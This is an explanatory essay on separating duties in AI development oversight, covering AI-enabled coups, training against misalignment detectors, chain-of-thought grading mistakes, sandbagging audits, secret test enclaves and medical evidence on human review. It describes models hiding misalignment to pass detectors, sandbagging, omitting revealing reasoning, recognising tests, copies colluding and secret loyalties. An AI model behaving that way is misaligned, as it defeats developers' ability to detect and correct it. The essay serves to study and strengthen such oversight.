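Suppose a developer releases a model if the evidence favours release, holds it back if the evidence is against, and releases it with restrictions if there is no evidence or the evidence on the two sides cancels out. The developer cannot see how hard an investigator searches for evidence, so it can base the reward only on the decision. If it rewards a clear decision, either to release the model or to hold it back, an investigator who finds a reason to hold it back has an incentive to stop searching, because a reason for release would cancel the first finding and lose the reward. If it rewards a restricted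 release, the investigator can earn the reward by finding nothing.

The company can solve this problem by using two advocates, one rewarded if it releases the model and the other if it holds the model back. Each then has a reason to search hard for evidence on their own side. If both find it, the evidence cancels out and neither earns the reward, but searching less would not have earned it for either of them. Under these assumptions, the company cannot afford to pay for an impartial investigator.

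Advocates will also hide evidence that hurts their cause. Setting them against each other works only if each can find what the other hides and the person who decides can weigh the two cases. At most developers, the product team is already an effective advocate for release, with its customers, revenue forecasts and launch date. A red team, which attacks a system to find its faults, can be the opposing advocate if the company judges it by the faults it finds. But three red-teamers with little computing power are a poor match for a department of several hundred, even if the two groups have equal rank on the organisation chart.

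### When leaders no longer need many people

In all these models, the principal is assumed to want the truth. If the chief executive or the board would rather launch a dangerous AI model, or use it to gain power, even perfectly honest supervisors will be reporting to the wrong person. Traditionally, another check on leaders has been that they need other people to carry out their plans, and those people can refuse, work slowly, tell others or resign. In 2018, for example, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it.

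*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check. It describes three ways AI might help a very small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. People who run an AI project could secretly train its systems to serve them, and other institutions might then adopt those systems without knowing. Or a few insiders could keep for themselves AI that is far better than any person at strategy, hacking or weapons design. In each case, the group would no longer have to win over the people whose work it would otherwise need.

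Anthropic makes a similar argument in the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values and character the company wants the model to have. Anthropic notes that people who tried to take power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to cooperate. It therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts require, and to refuse to help even when Anthropic asks.

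Replacing employees with AI can make a secret and improper project easier to carry out. Suppose the project needs 50 employees, each with a 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 go along is about 8%. If AI does most of the work and only five employees are needed, the chance is 77%. If 50 copies of a single model replace the employees and all respond to the same request in the same way, a 5% chance of refusal leaves a 95% chance that the project goes ahead. But this uniformity also supports Anthropic's approach, because a model that reliably refuses will do so in every copy.

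People do not decide independently either. Companies hire employees who share their aims, and one brave refusal can lead to many others, and general silence can persuade everyone to comply. Employees also do not always use their power to support oversight. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had just dismissed. A leader's dependence on staff cooperation helps only if the staff object to the right things.

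Claude's refusal would also be a weaker check than an employee's. Anthropic asks Claude in its constitution to rule out, for now, reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because it doesn't yet trust Claude's judgment about when to do so. That caution is reasonable, since a model could easily misread a situation and accuse innocent people. But it means the refusal stops only the work given to Claude and alerts nobody else. The leader can try another model, or train Claude not to refuse. Anthropic says in the same document that it maintains internal mechanisms to prevent its official channels from training and deploying Claude in harmful ways, and that it aims to strengthen them. The value of Claude's refusal depends heavily on those mechanisms.

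Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers write rules against helping with coups into the documents that govern their models' behaviour, and test whether the models follow them. Under their proposals, developers would also have several outside parties audit the models for secret loyalties, and secure their systems so that insiders cannot add such loyalties unnoticed. Developers would disclose how they use their computing power, and share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties. Inside a company, this would mean that the people who can change a model's training do not also check the model for secret loyalties, and that no small group can use the most capable model without others seeing what the group is doing.

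Sharing capabilities widely could prevent a monopoly but give more small groups the means to cause disruption. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos models, predicts that similar hacking abilities will reach competitors and eventually openly available models. Coordinated attacks on important digital infrastructure would then require fewer people. The post reports no such attack. A developer could instead share with a limited number of accountable institutions, but somebody would have to choose them.

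People who want power have a reason to seek control over who oversees AI companies. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter imagined, without endorsing this cynical view, that leaders would respond to the danger by installing their own allies as supervisors of AI companies. A reply pointed out that only one person or small group can win a contest for that control, so anyone who enters it will probably lose. This gives rivals a reason to agree on neutral supervisors, unless each of them is confident of winning.

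### When the developer trains the supervisor

The supervisor in Tirole's model is a person who responds to rewards. An automated reviewer has no salary or career, so ordinary bribery doesn't work on it, but a product lead who controls the reviewer can change its decisions directly. If the reviewer gives each proposed change a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 60, the lead can raise the limit to 80, rewrite the instructions, or choose a version of the AI model that flags fewer changes. This resembles paying a supervisor not to look, except that it costs almost nothing, needs no accomplice, and affects every later decision.

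Tampering with an automated reviewer may also be easier to detect than a favour between colleagues, which leaves little trace, because a computer system can record every change to its limit or instructions. Someone outside the product lead's reporting line could run the old and new versions on the same planted faults and see which ones the new version lets through. The models of collusion therefore still apply, but to the people who control the reviewer. Separation of duties then requires that nobody whose work the reviewer checks can change its training, instructions or limits, or erase the records.

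This is difficult when AI agents write much of the training code. In the scoring flaw example, the agent's faulty change would affect any automated reviewer that the developer later built from the new model. That reviewer might accidentally be too lenient on long answers that start well. An agent or employee could also make a similar change on purpose to get the same result.

Laffont and Martimort's result may not apply well to two runs of the same model. A developer can enforce an information barrier more strictly between runs than between people, by controlling what each run receives. But the barrier discourages side deals because neither supervisor knows what the other will do, and a model may be able to predict its copy's behaviour quite well by considering what it would do in the same position. Similar models also tend to make the same mistakes, which adds to the problem. Finding out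 whether current models would use such predictions to collude will take experiments, since it can't be derived from the economic theory.

The case for advocates also changes when the investigators are AI systems. A company can instruct an AI investigator to look for evidence on both sides, and the investigator does not lose a bonus if the second discovery cancels the first. But if its training rewarded confident verdicts, it might stop early for much the same reason as the human investigator. Opposed roles are easy to assign to AI systems, so a developer could use both a single investigator and opposing advocates, then compare the evidence they find. It should still ask who wrote the instructions for the side that argues against release.

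### What separation costs

Every additional approval takes time and blocks some good proposals. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2013) considers two kinds of error, accepting a bad proposal and rejecting a good one. In the earlier example, two independent reviewers each err 10% of the time. Requiring both to approve, instead of just one, lowers the chance of accepting a bad proposal from 10% to 1% and raises the chance of rejecting a good one from 10% to 19%. Both rates change by nine percentage points, so if one proposal in 100 is bad, the second approval is worthwhile only when accepting a bad proposal does more than 99 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That could well be true of releasing a dangerous model, which nobody can fully recall once copies have spread, but it is unlikely for a small change to an internal website.

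Several supervisors can also get in each other's way. Hiriart and colleagues cite work by Shleifer and Vishny in which each official who controls a company demands a separate bribe, and the total becomes excessive. Honest reviewers can cause a milder form of this problem if each insists on one more test before signing. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that a company is less efficient under two regulators than under one, but also gains less from its private information. He attributes the existence of several regulators to governments' limited ability to commit themselves. Developers have the same weakness. A company may sincerely promise to hold back a dangerous model, then reconsider when a competitor launches first. The promise is harder to abandon if a second body has to agree.

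Divided authority also makes it easier to shift blame. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "many hands" for almost the reverse of Anthropic's concern. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The engineer can point to the safety team's tests, and the safety team can point to the committee's decision to launch. A developer can limit this by naming one person who is responsible for the release and asking each reviewer to sign a specific statement, such as "I tested answers of more than 5,000 words", which is much harder to disown than "approved".

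The remaining drawback is lost information. Hiriart and colleagues note that a monitor's long relationship with a company makes collusion easier, which is a reason to rotate reviewers. But reviewers also learn over time where the faults usually are. A developer can keep at least one reviewer who knows the system well by rotating only some of them at a time. In Laffont and Martimort's model, an information barrier separates the two supervisors, but both can still report to the principal. Such a barrier doesn't justify hiding ordinary technical facts from people who need them. In the scoring flaw example, the safety team had never heard of the change to the grading program. If the engineers had told the team that the program now reused scores for answers with matching openings, the team could have tested long answers without learning that the automated reviewer had passed the change.

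## Keeping safety tests apart from training

The safety team can write better tests if engineers explain how the grading program works. Sharing information in the other direction, from the testers to the people who train the model, is more dangerous. If the training team knows which long answers the safety team will use, it can train the model to do well on those, and the result will reveal little about any others. Leaked exam papers cause the same problem in schools, but the effect can be much stronger for an AI model because training repeatedly adjusts the model towards whatever earns a good score.

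### Training against a detector and validating with one

Suppose a developer has a detector, a test meant to distinguish misaligned models (those pursuing aims the developer did not intend) from sound ones. Of 200 candidate models, half are misaligned. The detector passes 90% of the sound models and 10% of the misaligned ones, so 90 sound models and 10 misaligned ones pass. A model that passes therefore has a 10% chance of being misaligned.

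The developer in this example uses the detector for validation. It trains each model without the detector, tests the finished model, and discards it if it fails. The developer could instead train against the detector, running it throughout training and adjusting the model until it passes. Suppose this raises the pass rate of misaligned models to 80% without making any of them sound. Now 90 sound models and 80 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 47% chance of being misaligned. The chance was 50% before the test, so the developer has learned almost nothing from the result, even though the detector hasn't changed.

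The same calculation in odds makes the cause easier to see:

odds of misalignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of misaligned models ÷ pass rate of sound models)

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott (2025) makes a more pessimistic assumption, that nine in ten candidate models are misaligned, and uses a detector as accurate as the one above. With validation, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Training against the detector probably leaves the chance at 10%, the same as with no detector, because he assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very similar to one that passes, so a tiny adjustment is enough to hide the problem. The 50% follows arithmetically from his assumptions, but he acknowledges that the 10% does not, because nobody can be sure which path training will take.

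He imagines a person who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. If she stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if she puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, the first person to claim the money may just have looked up the translation.

Validation is expensive because the developer has to discard every model that fails. With the first set of numbers, half of all candidates fail, so the developer trains two models on average to get one that passes. With MacDermott's numbers, it trains between five and six. A company whose largest training runs take months would find it very hard to discard that many models, and would be tempted to adjust a failed model until it passed.

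Training against a detector isn't always a mistake, since it might make some misaligned models aligned. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, and that developers should train on some measures and hold others in reserve. In the first example, training made misaligned models eight times as likely to pass. By the odds formula, it would also have to cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of eight, from 1:1 to 1:8, for the developer to do as well as with validation. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, says in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that training against a detector is more useful the more robust the detector is. But the developer can't use the same detector to find out whether the odds fell, because models that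 have become aligned and models that have learned to hide their misalignment both pass.

It could use a second detector. The following figures assume that the two detectors are equally accurate and make independent errors, that half the candidates are misaligned, and that a model must pass both:

| What the developer does | Misaligned models that pass | Sound models that pass | Chance that a passing model is misaligned |
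|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back one detector | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Trains against one detector | 80% | 90% | 47% |
| Holds back two detectors | 1% | 81% | 1% |
| Trains against one and holds back the other | 8% | 81% | 9% |
| The same, but training also teaches half of the misaligned models to pass the second detector | 40% | 81% | 33% |

Keeping one detector out of training recovers most of the lost evidence, unless the effects of training against the other detector carry over to it. A developer could measure this by training a throwaway copy of the model against one detector, then checking how well the others catch the remaining misbehaviour. Without that experiment, the developer can only guess which of the last two rows applies.

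Tests for dangerous capabilities need almost the opposite treatment, because a model might deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes an attempt to distinguish models that hid their abilities from models that did not. Asking the models in different ways was unreliable. Training them on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought out their full ability, but it sometimes also raised the scores of honest models, which were then wrongly accused of sandbagging. The paper recommends such training before a capability test. This is compatible with MacDermott's argument, because the test measures the most a model can do, not how it is inclined to behave. The developer can also train a copy for the test and then delete it.

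### Repeated tests

A test held back from training also becomes less reliable with repeated use, only more slowly. Developers use what they learn from a model's failures to decide what to try next, so each result has some influence on later models. MacDermott accepts that a developer can tune its methods too closely to a validation test, but says that in ordinary machine learning this is a far smaller problem than training on the test. Much of the difference comes from how much information developers get from the test. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, so twenty verdicts carry at most twenty bits, while a reinforcement learning run may use millions of scores. Testers reveal much more than one bit if they give developers a list of failed questions.

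The number of failed attempts also matters. In MacDermott's calculation, each training method has an independent chance of working. One reader objected that the methods will probably succeed or fail together, since nearly all of them will work if alignment is easy and almost none if it is hard. In the extreme case, either all of a developer's candidates are sound or all are misaligned, with equal probability. If the first candidate passes the detector, the chance of misalignment is 10%. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the chance is 50%. After two failures and a pass, it is 90%. A release committee that sees only the final pass would think the chance was 10% in all three cases, so the testers should record every attempt and show the committee all of them.

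Companies do test many versions of a model. The research site MINT Research cites a finding by Singh, Nan and colleagues that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. That finding came from research on performance rankings, but testing many variants is a worse problem for a safety test. If all 27 variants were misaligned and each had an independent 10% chance of passing, there would be a 94% chance that at least one passed.

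Developers still have good reason to use some safety tests in development. In July 2026, OpenAI described building new evaluations from the failures of a model in internal use. When it improved the model's results on them, the model also behaved more safely in real use. But the evidence of improvement came from real use, and a high score on those evaluations would be weak evidence that the next model is safe.

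### Graders that cannot read the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is valuable for detecting cheating, because a model may write down a plan to cheat. During reinforcement learning, a grader that reads the chain of thought could lower the model's score for writing such a plan. The model might then learn not to cheat, or it might learn to cheat without mentioning it, and the scores could look the same in both cases.

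In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines meant to prevent this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is to keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model.

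OpenAI's monitors, by contrast, read the reasoning. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes an AI reviewer that checks an agent's reasoning and tool use for signs of deception or unauthorised actions, including during frontier training runs. The company therefore applies MacDermott's distinction within a single run, because the grader that shapes the model cannot read the reasoning that the monitor uses to raise alarms. That separation would be lost if someone later used the alarms as training scores, even for the sensible purpose of discouraging whatever triggered them.

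The rule is also easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines how OpenAI accidentally let graders see the chains of thought of several recent models. OpenAI discovered this by building a system to detect such mistakes and running it on past training. For the model GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Anthropic made a similar mistake with three models, including Mythos, exposing the reasoning in 8% of training episodes.

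OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little damage. The graders' scores showed no easily measured difference when they could see the reasoning. The models' monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from their reasoning and actions, stayed about the same. OpenAI also tested how much grading of this kind it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had.

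Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had. His remaining doubt was about rare events. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then, that would be 15 attempts in a million, too few to show up in the average score. Over ten million attempts, though, the grader would still have punished the model 150 times for revealing something its developer badly needed to know. The model could learn to leave out such remarks without changing its monitorability score. The reviewer put the chance that the mistake had suppressed evidence of this kind at perhaps 3%. OpenAI staff told him they considered his scenario improbable but could not share their reasons.

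He also warned against relying too heavily on the rule itself. Even when a grader sees only the final answers, training can change how a model reasons, and a developer that trains new models on the output of old ones may pass on reasoning that earlier training had already distorted. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for hidden aims, describes a slower way that training can distort reasoning, in a proposal summarised by MINT Research. A developer sees alarming reasoning, adds some training examples with nicer reasoning, and repeats this whenever the problem returns. Each correction is reasonable, but enough of them become "hard to distinguish from training directly against the CoT" (the model's chain of thought). Apollo has also found signs that a model can become more inclined during training to satisfy its grader against its developer's wishes. An auditor would need the history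 of the corrections to notice any of this, since the final model may look fine.

### Questions the developer cannot see

Outside evaluators usually test a company's model by sending it questions over the internet, which gives the company those questions in readable form. The questions may then end up in the next model's training data, even if nobody at the company means to cheat. Google DeepMind (2026) calls this benchmark contamination and says it limits how far people can trust the test results.

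In August 2026, Google and several partners reported an attempt to keep safety tests apart from training. MLCommons, an industry consortium, maintains a set of safety tests called AILuminate and keeps some questions in reserve to replace those in use. AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on unused questions from this reserve. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private questions.

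According to MINT Research, the model ran in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. Google and AVERI first approved the software that would run there. Google could black out secret parts of its code, but those parts could call only functions on an approved list, none of which could send data out. The hardware then confirmed that the enclave was running the approved software. Google loaded the encrypted model, and AVERI loaded the encrypted questions. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The procedure kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's inner workings hidden from AVERI.

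The pilot fell short of this design in two ways. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code. Google's own services also signed the hardware's confirmation, so a suspicious outsider would still have to trust Google to some degree. The model was small enough to run on a single chip, unlike the largest models. The test added less than 5% to the computing required, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the pilot is evidence that such a test is feasible but does not show that the model is safe. The report also revealed a little about the test to Google, as any useful feedback would.

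Keeping test questions secret doesn't help much if the model can recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), written with Apollo, reports that a training method cut the rate of covert actions about thirtyfold, but some of the improvement may have come from models behaving well because they recognised the tests. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers track how often models recognise a test and set a rate above which they will not proceed.

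### Whom to separate, and from what

The people who choose a model's training data and rewards should not write or see the tests that the developer holds in reserve, but they need to know when a model fails. It is usually a fair compromise for the testers to describe the kind of failure ("the model approves long answers with nonsense at the end") and withhold the questions. The training team will waste months if it learns only that the model failed, but if it receives every transcript, it could train away the visible failure without fixing the underlying problem.

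Test data needs its own barrier because it can leak into training even if the testing and training teams never talk. The questions, the model's answers, and published papers that quote them can all end up in a later training set. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and OpenMined, which supplied the software for the Google pilot, have demonstrated how outsiders can query a training dataset that isn't public. The owner of a secret test might use the same approach to search for its own questions. However, publishing a test lets other researchers check it. OpenAI has published data and code for its monitorability tests, although some of the tests depend on private or restricted data.

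The newest difficulty is that AI agents can have access to a developer's code. An agent working on the training program could also open the folder of reserve tests. If the developer later trains a model on records of the agent's work, the tests enter the training data. The developer therefore has to restrict what each agent can read, as it would for an employee, and keep records of testing work out of training. It should also log every change to what a grader receives. A programmer could expose the chain of thought by sending the grader a whole transcript instead of the final answer. This may take only a one-line change, which would look harmless to a hurried reviewer.

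A single firm can set up most of these barriers but will struggle to maintain them. If a safety team finds a serious fault a month before a launch, it would seem absurd to withhold the examples from the engineers who could fix it. The best course is probably to share the examples, stop counting them as independent evidence, and write new ones. But a small safety team may not be able to write good tests as fast as a large training team uses them up. Screening what goes into training is also imperfect. Anthropic checks its training environments for flaws before using them, but MINT Research quotes the company's admission that the process "did not catch every problematic environment in time to avoid training on it".

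Safety tests can also lose their value when they are used repeatedly as gates between stages of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company measures monitorability during training and before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The review is validation as long as a failure stops the model or sends the developer back to find the cause. If the team instead adjusts the model and repeats the same measurement until it passes, the review gradually becomes part of the training. The two can look identical to outsiders because both end with a model that passed.

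A firm also struggles to prove that it kept its own reserve tests secret, because the executives who promise not to look at them can still do so. Tests held by someone else avoid that problem, but they do not reveal what the developer rewarded during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* report that, under agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026, Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and the research group Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

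## What human reviewers catch and miss

Barriers between teams can guard against conflicts of interest and leaked tests, but they don't make reviewers good at finding faults. A developer deciding how much to rely on human review needs to know how often people miss faults and what makes them miss more.

Much of the best evidence on human review comes from hospitals. They make the same kind of decision thousands of times and often find out later who was right, while software companies rarely do either.

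### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews the medical experiments and considers one by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

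Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the system's suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment shows that even experts can be badly misled, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at work, because no patient depended on the ratings and the system made far more mistakes than real ones do.

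A machine can also mislead people by raising no alarm. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without the prompts, and 39% when they worked with them.

Suppose an automated code reviewer misses 10% of faults. If an engineer finds 71% of those, 2.9% of all faults go undetected. If seeing the automated verdict first lowers the share the engineer finds to 39%, 6.1% go undetected. That is about twice as many, although neither the engineer's ability nor the model has changed. In the joint-miss formula, showing the verdict raises ρ. The experiment was small and the researchers deliberately filled it with AI errors, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

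When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert, the doctors' accuracy suffered about equally, so replacing the machine's verdict with a trusted colleague's might not help much. Training did not fully protect doctors from wrong advice either. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

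How easily a person can check the advice also matters. Goh and colleagues had 50 doctors work through difficult case descriptions, some with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez's suggested explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that a radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. An AI agent's fluent explanation of a code change is more like the diagnosis than the marked spot.

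### Tiredness, rare faults and lost practice

Reviewers pay less attention when they are tired, interrupted or overloaded, and a programmer who has to approve a coding agent's commands all day may well be all three. Rare faults are hard to catch even for a rested reviewer, who has little reason to expect them.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows how rare a reviewer's target can be. It reports early results from MASAI, a large Swedish trial in which an AI system sorted mammograms by risk. In the low-risk group, about three-quarters of the images, radiologists found six cancers in 30,464 examinations, or about one in 5,000. At the paper's assumed speed of 50 examinations an hour, a radiologist would find about one cancer every 100 hours. A radiologist who wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy women, the trial's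 overall rate, would raise about 75 false alarms in that time.

A reader who rarely sees a real case learns that a suspicion is almost always mistaken, and may sensibly demand stronger evidence before raising one. This reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss the one real case. Lång and colleagues expected this adjustment and tried to benefit from it by telling radiologists the risk score, so that they would be less suspicious of low-risk images and more suspicious of high-risk ones. Code review differs from cancer screening because a person who wanted to slip bad code past a reviewer could exploit this adjustment by making the change look routine.

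People may also lose skill when a machine does part of the work. Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in patients or season could explain the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, engineers who back up an automated reviewer may also be out of practice when it fails.

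Someone who reviews an automated system's output one case at a time may never discover that the system performs badly. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone outside the company that made it had evaluated it. When researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time and had no way to count the cases the model missed. Similarly, an engineer who reads only the changes that an automated reviewer flags can't tell how many problems it misses.

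### Does a person improve on the model?

The broadest evidence from before 2025 comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. The studies were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most predate today's AI agents. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This is a demanding comparison, since a pair can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

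Combinations of people and AI did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. That makes sense if people have to know a task well to tell when the AI is wrong, and otherwise overrule good answers along with bad ones. As models improve, people will presumably be the weaker partner at more tasks. Approving a code change or a release is a decision, and MIT Sloan, where the researchers work, said that combinations often fell short on decisions but had more potential in creative work.

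Average accuracy is the wrong measure for a developer, though. An engineer who rejects 20 sound changes and stops one that would have exposed customers' data has made the combination of engineer and model less accurate, but the company is still better off. The result is evidence against using people to improve a model's ordinary decisions. It is weaker evidence against using them to stop a few disastrous ones, and few experiments of this kind are large enough to measure how well they do that.

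*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) used the same data to challenge the pessimistic reading. It found that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical participant attended one session, made about 30 decisions without practice, and was never told which were correct. Only ten of the 74 papers included experiments in which participants were told the right answer after each case.

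Berger and colleagues measured performance with Hedges' g, which is the difference between the combination and the better of the two alone, divided by the standard deviation. It is above zero if the combination wins. Their estimates, with 95% credible intervals, were:

| What participants received | Hedges' g | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
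| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The intervals for the effect of feedback are wide and include zero. None of the experiments varied feedback alone, so those that provided it may also have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative. Their strongest finding is that explanations were associated with clearly worse results when people could not find out whether the AI had been right. That should worry a developer whose engineers read an agent's account of its own change, approve the change, and hear nothing more unless something breaks.

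### Two nurses and one check

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose before giving it, much as a developer might require two engineers to approve a change. Westbrook and colleagues studied this practice at a children's hospital in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. To find errors, a reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked compared the observations with the medical records.

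The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses skipped or did not finish it for only 6.5% of them. But the check was independent, meaning that the second nurse worked without hearing what the first had found, for only 36 doses (1%). For 3,296 doses the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse told the other something that could influence the answer, such as "this is five milligrams, isn't it?"

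Doses with a required double-check were about as likely to contain an error as those without one. The odds ratio was 0.89, where 1 means no difference, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.21. A modest benefit is therefore still possible, but the hospital spent a lot of time on the checks. Each took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses. The study doesn't show how well independent checks work, because the nurses made so few of them.

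When the hospital left the decision to the nurses, they double-checked about a quarter of the doses, and those doses were less likely to have errors (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses might check more attentively when they have a reason to. They might also choose to check when they have more time, and the extra time alone could reduce errors. Since nobody assigned the checks at random, the study cannot separate these explanations.

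*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* shows more directly how a check can fail. It reports 29 drug-ordering or preparation errors that staff could still have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses had checked the incorrect step and had not noticed the error.

The wider evidence is thin. Koyama and colleagues found only 13 studies for their 2019 review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, and concluded that they did not provide enough evidence that two checkers are better than one. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously. The two positions are compatible because the double checks done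 in most hospitals are seldom independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists common obstacles, including interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse. A software company can easily remove at least one source of priming by setting its review program to hide the first engineer's comments until the second has finished.

### Choosing which images need two readers

The MASAI trial tested a way to use scarce reviewers better. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which the AI system Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

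The AI system also helped the radiologists find cancers. They could see the risk score from the start, and for scores of 8 or more they read the images first without and then with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to call back the women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but a radiologist always made the final decision. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to choose which group's images to read.

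*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results after two years of follow-up. The most important result is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

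| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms. The evidence that they missed fewer is weaker. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, in exchange for less reading. The ratio of interval cancer rates with and without AI support was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the new procedure met the criterion for non-inferiority. But the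 confidence interval also includes 1, so the 11 fewer interval cancers could easily be chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", which matches the count but is a stronger claim than the statistics support.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Most of the gain came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If all 76 would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11, so many of the extra cancers were probably growing slowly. Finding them early could save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary treatment.

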